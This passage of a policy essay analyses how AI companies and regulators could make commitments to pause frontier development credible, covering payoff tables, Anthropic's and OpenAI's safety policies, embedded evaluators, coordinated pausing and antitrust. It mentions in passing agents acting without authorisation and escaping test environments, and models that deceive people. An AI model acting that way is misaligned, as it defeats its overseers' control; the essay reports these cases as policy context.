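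The agency needs the power to lift pauses that it has ordered or extended, but it can hardly force a company to run a model that the company considers dangerous. If a hospital depends on the model, the agency could instead require the company to provide a fallback.

An agency could also deal with a fault that several companies share. When it emerged that Takata's airbags could explode, the American road safety agency coordinated the recalls of 19 carmakers. If one AI company reported a new way to bypass its safeguards, an agency could ask the others to test for it that week and require restrictions on any system where it worked. A company could warn its rivals but couldn't require them to test or restrict their systems.

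An agency considering a car recall can buy the car and test it. To judge an AI incident, it would need the company's logs and staff who can interpret them. A duty to report faults could also discourage companies from looking for them, so the law would have to prevent this, for example by penalising late reports and treating prompt ones leniently.

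## Do advance commitments hold when keeping them is costly?

AI companies improvised most of their pauses in 2025 and 2026, so those cases are weak evidence about whether a company will keep a written promise to pause when doing so is expensive. Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*, meaning that a promise that is best to make may not be best to keep when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain and announces that it will never build flood defences there. If people build houses there anyway, the government's best choice is then to protect them. People know this, so they build, and the government pays for the defences it had ruled out.

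An AI company has less reason to keep a promise to pause than to make one. While a dangerous model is years away, the promise is easy to make and reassures staff, customers and lawmakers. By the time the model exists, the company has already had those benefits, and it may lose revenue and its lead over competitors if it pauses.

### Promises made alone and conditional promises

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described leading companies as increasingly willing to slow down but unable to risk doing so alone. The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate why. Two equally advanced companies can each pause training or continue. The first number in each cell is Company A's monthly gain, and the second is Company B's.

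| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A continues | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies would rather pause together than race, because racing is dangerous. But if A promises to pause whatever happens, B does better by continuing, for a payoff of 5 instead of 3. A then gets 0, and could get 1 by breaking its promise.

Now suppose A promises to pause only while B does too. If B believes this, it can expect 3 a month from pausing or 1 from continuing, so it pauses. Each company could still cheat by training in secret, which is worth 5 a month until the other finds out and 1 a month afterwards. Over a 12-month pause, keeping the promise is worth 36, while cheating from the start is worth 12 plus 4 for every month it goes unnoticed. A company therefore gains by cheating from the start if detection takes more than six months. If detection takes one month, a company still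 gains by secretly restarting once less than two months of the pause remain, unless it wants its rival to trust it again later.

A promise that only one company makes can hold if the danger comes mainly from that company's own system. If pausing alone were worth 2 to A instead of 0, because it prevented a disaster that A would be blamed for, A would pause even while B continued. OpenAI's training pauses in August and September 2026 are closer to this case, because OpenAI was trying to contain its own agents.

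### Anthropic's changed promise

The clearest test so far is the policy that Anthropic published in September 2023, which sorted models into safety levels loosely based on those that laboratories use for dangerous microbes (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic's models at the time were at Level 2. A model would reach Level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could survive and copy itself without human help. Each level required security measures before training and safeguards before release. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build stronger models grew faster than its ability to meet these requirements.

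Anthropic described this promise as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*. In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic also ruled out using competitors' equally dangerous models as an excuse to give its own model a lower safety level, since that could start a "race to the bottom".

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave the company more discretion than before. If a model needed Level 3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, gave the company much more discretion. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them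 unilaterally".

For the most capable models, Anthropic promises much less than it recommends for the industry. If a model could greatly speed up AI research, Anthropic promises ambitious security projects and complete logs of its critical development work. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even teams backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal such a model to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard itself.

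Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. The first was a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. The second was that Anthropic could not specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough.

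Anthropic now publishes safety goals in place of the old promise and grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months and aims to have outside experts review them. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, reached by July 2026, kept the separate recommendations for the industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

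In a conditional promise quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so in a verifiable ...". Tech Trenches objected that Anthropic would never have to keep this promise, because at least one rival would always refuse. This objection is strongest if every rival has to join. If five rivals each had an independent 90 per cent chance of joining, the chance of all five joining would be 59 per cent. Anthropic could make the promise more credible by naming the companies whose participation would be enough.

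As far as the public record shows, Anthropic changed its promise before it had to choose between pausing and breaking it. Time inconsistency predicts this, but a company that had honestly learned something might do the same. Anthropic already knew about competitive pressure in 2023, when it wrote a footnote about it, so it didn't learn that reason from experience. The difficulty of writing tests is more persuasive as a lesson from experience, since the company had spent more than two years trying to write and run them. But difficulty in writing thresholds is a reason to revise them, and doesn't by itself justify making the promise to pause depend on competitors.

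### OpenAI's adjustment clause

Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

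These conditions are better than an unwritten exception because they require OpenAI to admit publicly what it is doing. But they set a low minimum for safeguards. If OpenAI's filters normally had to block 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and a rival released a similar model whose filters blocked 60 per cent, an OpenAI filter that blocked 70 per cent would still be "more protective" than the rival's. The requirement about overall risk should prevent a drop that large, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that requirement.

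The clause also makes sense only for dangers that rivals' models pose too, such as misuse. A rival's carelessness doesn't justify relaxing the safeguards that confine OpenAI's own agents to their test environments.

### Rules for situations that nobody foresaw

Fixed rules can also fail without competitive pressure, because the people who wrote them may not have foreseen the situation. The companies' capability thresholds did not cover the main problem of summer 2026, agents doing things that nobody had authorised. Anthropic expected this kind of difficulty in 2023. It compared its task to "building the airplane while flying it", defined only Levels 2 and 3, and promised to define Level 4 before training a Level 3 model. A company that follows an outdated rule exactly may stop something harmless while a new danger continues.

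Advance rules can still be useful even if companies later change them. Companies can revise a rule and publish their reasons, as Austin's modellers did when they recalculated their hospital triggers. If the original rule was published, outsiders can compare it with the new one. Anthropic's 2023 text, for example, made it possible to show that its promise had become weaker.

But publishing reasons didn't stop Anthropic from weakening the promise, so the revision process itself needs to make rules harder to weaken. Kydland and Prescott suggested that new rules for economic policy take effect only after two years, so that officials could not change a rule to escape a current problem. Two years is far too long for AI, but a company could require 90 days' notice before it loosens a rule and let itself tighten one immediately. OpenAI currently does almost the opposite in its Governance Framework,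 which lets it publish a change up to 30 days after making it.

With such a notice period, a company could still change a rule that had turned out to be wrong, but it couldn't drop the rule in the week a promising model failed a test. An emergency exception may be necessary, for example if a safeguard itself proves dangerous, but someone other than the chief executive should have to approve it.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

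A conditional promise also needs someone who can tell whether each company is keeping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes *embedded evaluators*, teams of outsiders (such as METR's) who work inside a company with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks and calls embedding them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* adds that the evaluators would be free to publish their findings, with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security.

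Evaluators could make cheating much less attractive. In the earlier example, if an evaluator noticed secret training within a week and the rival found out immediately, cheating throughout a 12-month pause would be worth about 13, compared with 36 for keeping the promise. The evaluators must therefore be allowed to tell the rival. A monthly statement that no training run above an agreed size had taken place would be enough, and it would not reveal any research.

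Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI soon promised the same. thezvi thinks neither has delivered the full access it promised, because even a company with good intentions has intellectual property to protect. This limitation is serious because the records that would reveal secret training are also among the most commercially sensitive.

Evaluators' independence is also a concern. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the article reports that some of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. None of this shows that anyone has softened a finding, but a rival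 would have more reason to distrust an evaluator with a $1 billion contract than one with past grants from a charity. A common fund that several companies pay into, as Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest, would address the concern about the contract.

### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a scheme in which several companies would pause together. It has five steps:

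1. Companies test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The developer notifies the other companies, which pause related work too.
4. They analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Each company resumes only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

The third step protects a company from losing its lead because it tested honestly, but it also means that one company's test result stops every company. A company that is behind loses less from a general pause than the leader does, so the others need to be able to check that company's result before they stop for long.

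Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. In the first, each company pauses voluntarily, and public pressure is the only enforcement. In the second, the companies sign an agreement. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and agree to pause when any model fails its tests. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. The later versions would be harder to set up but harder to leave.

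The main legal obstacle is antitrust law. Competitors normally may not agree to produce less or to release better products more slowly, because customers then pay more or wait longer. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could see an agreement to slow down AI as this kind of restriction under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Existing protections for joint research only partly cover such agreements. A company that signed one might also face claims from shareholders, or from private parties who said the delay had harmed them.

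Uncertainty about the law can discourage AI companies from cooperating even where cooperation would be legal. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes real concern inside these companies that working with competitors would attract regulators' attention, and notes that Anthropic has asked for official guidance on what is allowed. Amodei wants governments to host the companies' discussions and grant limited exemptions for safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

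Competition regulators have reason to be suspicious, because a meeting about slowing down could easily turn into a meeting about who releases what and when. An exemption from competition law could be narrow, covering only published agreements about safety tests and pauses, with officials present and no discussion of prices, customers or release dates beyond the pause itself. Requiring pauses by law would mostly avoid the problem, since each company would be obeying the government instead of an agreement with its rivals.

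### OpenAI's November proposal

OpenAI proposed shared standards on 30 November, the day Amodei published the second part of his essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time. Developers would also have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

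OpenAI favours setting the thresholds using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. If a model gave every correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10. At one in five it would be 5, so lower is better. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI regards perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ, and that the first threshold should depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the model.

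Perplexity has some qualities of a good trigger. It is a number that changes fairly smoothly, and outsiders could check it if every company used the same secret set of texts. But it is an indirect measure of danger. A company can make a model much better at acting on its own by training it through trial and reward, or by giving it new tools, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity could therefore stay the same despite the kind of progress that let agents break out of their tests.

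OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, and that its September pause in training and testing came at a "real competitive cost". It will now publish its progress on perplexity. This could help with the problem in the payoff table, because companies can respond to each other's progress only if they can see it. But the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds, and Altman called it "a high-level idea".

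### Making the promises compulsory

Amodei is more specific about enforcement. In September he called for checkpoints, where a model that reached a certain capability would need evidence of particular safety properties before it could advance. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in detail:

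- **Risk assessments.** Companies assess a new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
- **Compulsory tests.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and regulators can block training, internal use or release.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
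- **Pacing.** An agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation sets capability thresholds, which companies may not pass without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei doesn't propose figures for the thresholds, which will be the hardest part to agree on. He wants states to be free to set stricter rules and companies to remain liable for the harm they cause.

The speed limit illustrates the disadvantage of acting alone. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, between a sixth and a quarter of the wait Amodei would ask the law to impose on everyone. One would expect this gap from the payoff table, since a company can more easily accept a longer wait if its rivals have to wait too, though critics can still call it hypocritical.

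A law changes the payoffs by adding a penalty. In the table, a company gains 2 a month by continuing while its rival pauses. Pausing is the better choice only if the expected penalty exceeds 2 for each month of cheating. If regulators catch only half of violations, the penalty has to exceed 4. Existing fines may be too small for this. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to the Associated Press. The power to block a release would probably matter more to such a company than the fine.

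Companies can also comply with a law narrowly. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company could make only modest promises in the legal document and put its ambitious ones in the voluntary document, which a regulator could not enforce.

The heads of the leading AI companies disagree about how much power a regulator should have. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that can block a model immediately. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body that the industry pays for and the government oversees, starting with voluntary reviews. Altman wants an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries and companies and use access to advanced models as leverage. Amodei's agency would do the most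 to solve the commitment problem within one country, because no company would need to trust another. Only something like Altman's forum could do the same between countries, but many governments would have to agree to it first.

### Who benefits from a slowdown?

Some critics think these proposals mainly help the companies that make them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would suit the leader. The American Conservative predicts a cartel, since only rich, established companies could afford to meet demanding rules. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the risk to letting brand-name drug makers design the approval process for generics.

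It is unclear whether Anthropic's share price supports the critics. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay in training. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy them that day because MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the announcement.

Doubts about motives predate the proposals. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to win rules that favoured Anthropic. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) disagreed, judging that Clark and Dario Amodei sincerely believed what they said. Their company could still profit from rules they sincerely support, so it is more useful to ask whom a rule binds and who applies it. A pause that Anthropic starts, judges and ends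 by itself does badly on both counts. A law that an agency enforces does better, and Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

His proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, which partly addresses the worry about start-ups. But a start-up would still face the full burden just as it was about to catch up with the leaders. The agency could reduce that burden by paying for the tests itself.

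### The case against slowing down

Others oppose any slowdown, whoever controls it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. If neither government wants to slow down, an agreement between companies in one country may only help the other country.

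Amodei opposes a complete pause in AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead, so repeated delays would erase it unless the United States found another way to maintain it. Amodei proposes tighter controls on chip exports. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei estimates, and that the risk of losing it is therefore a weaker argument against pausing.

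Delay also harms people who would have benefited from AI sooner. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to speed up such cures. Suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year. If a six-week pause in training delayed all of that benefit by six weeks, about 115,000 more people would die. The pause would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a disaster that would kill 100 million people by more than about 0.12 percentage points. The actual number of deaths from a pause in training would probably be lower, because researchers could keep using the models they already have.

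Amodei also thinks that pausing in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not learn much from the weak models of the time about controlling stronger ones. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can study these problems directly, and he believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. This is the best reason to think a delay could now be worthwhile, but only if companies spend the time on that research.

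Supporters and opponents of an AI slowdown may disagree less about ordinary progress than they seem to. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to support an international system that could slow AI development. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi argues that most signatories want AI to improve at least as fast as their opponents want it to, and mainly want to prevent a sudden acceleration when AI begins to build its own successors. For them, restricting only the use of AI to build its successors would achieve most of what a general slowdown would, while delaying fewer new medicines and products.
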